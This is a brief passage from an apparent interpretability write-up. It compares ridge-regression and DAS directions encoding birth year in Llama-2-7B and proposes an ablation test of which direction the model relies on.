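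DAS optimises for the effect of an edit, so it can use such connections. This could explain part of the 26-degree gap between the ridge and DAS directions for birth year. Deleting each direction from Llama-2-7B and measuring how much worse the model becomes at naming the decade a person was born in would help to show which of them the model relies on.
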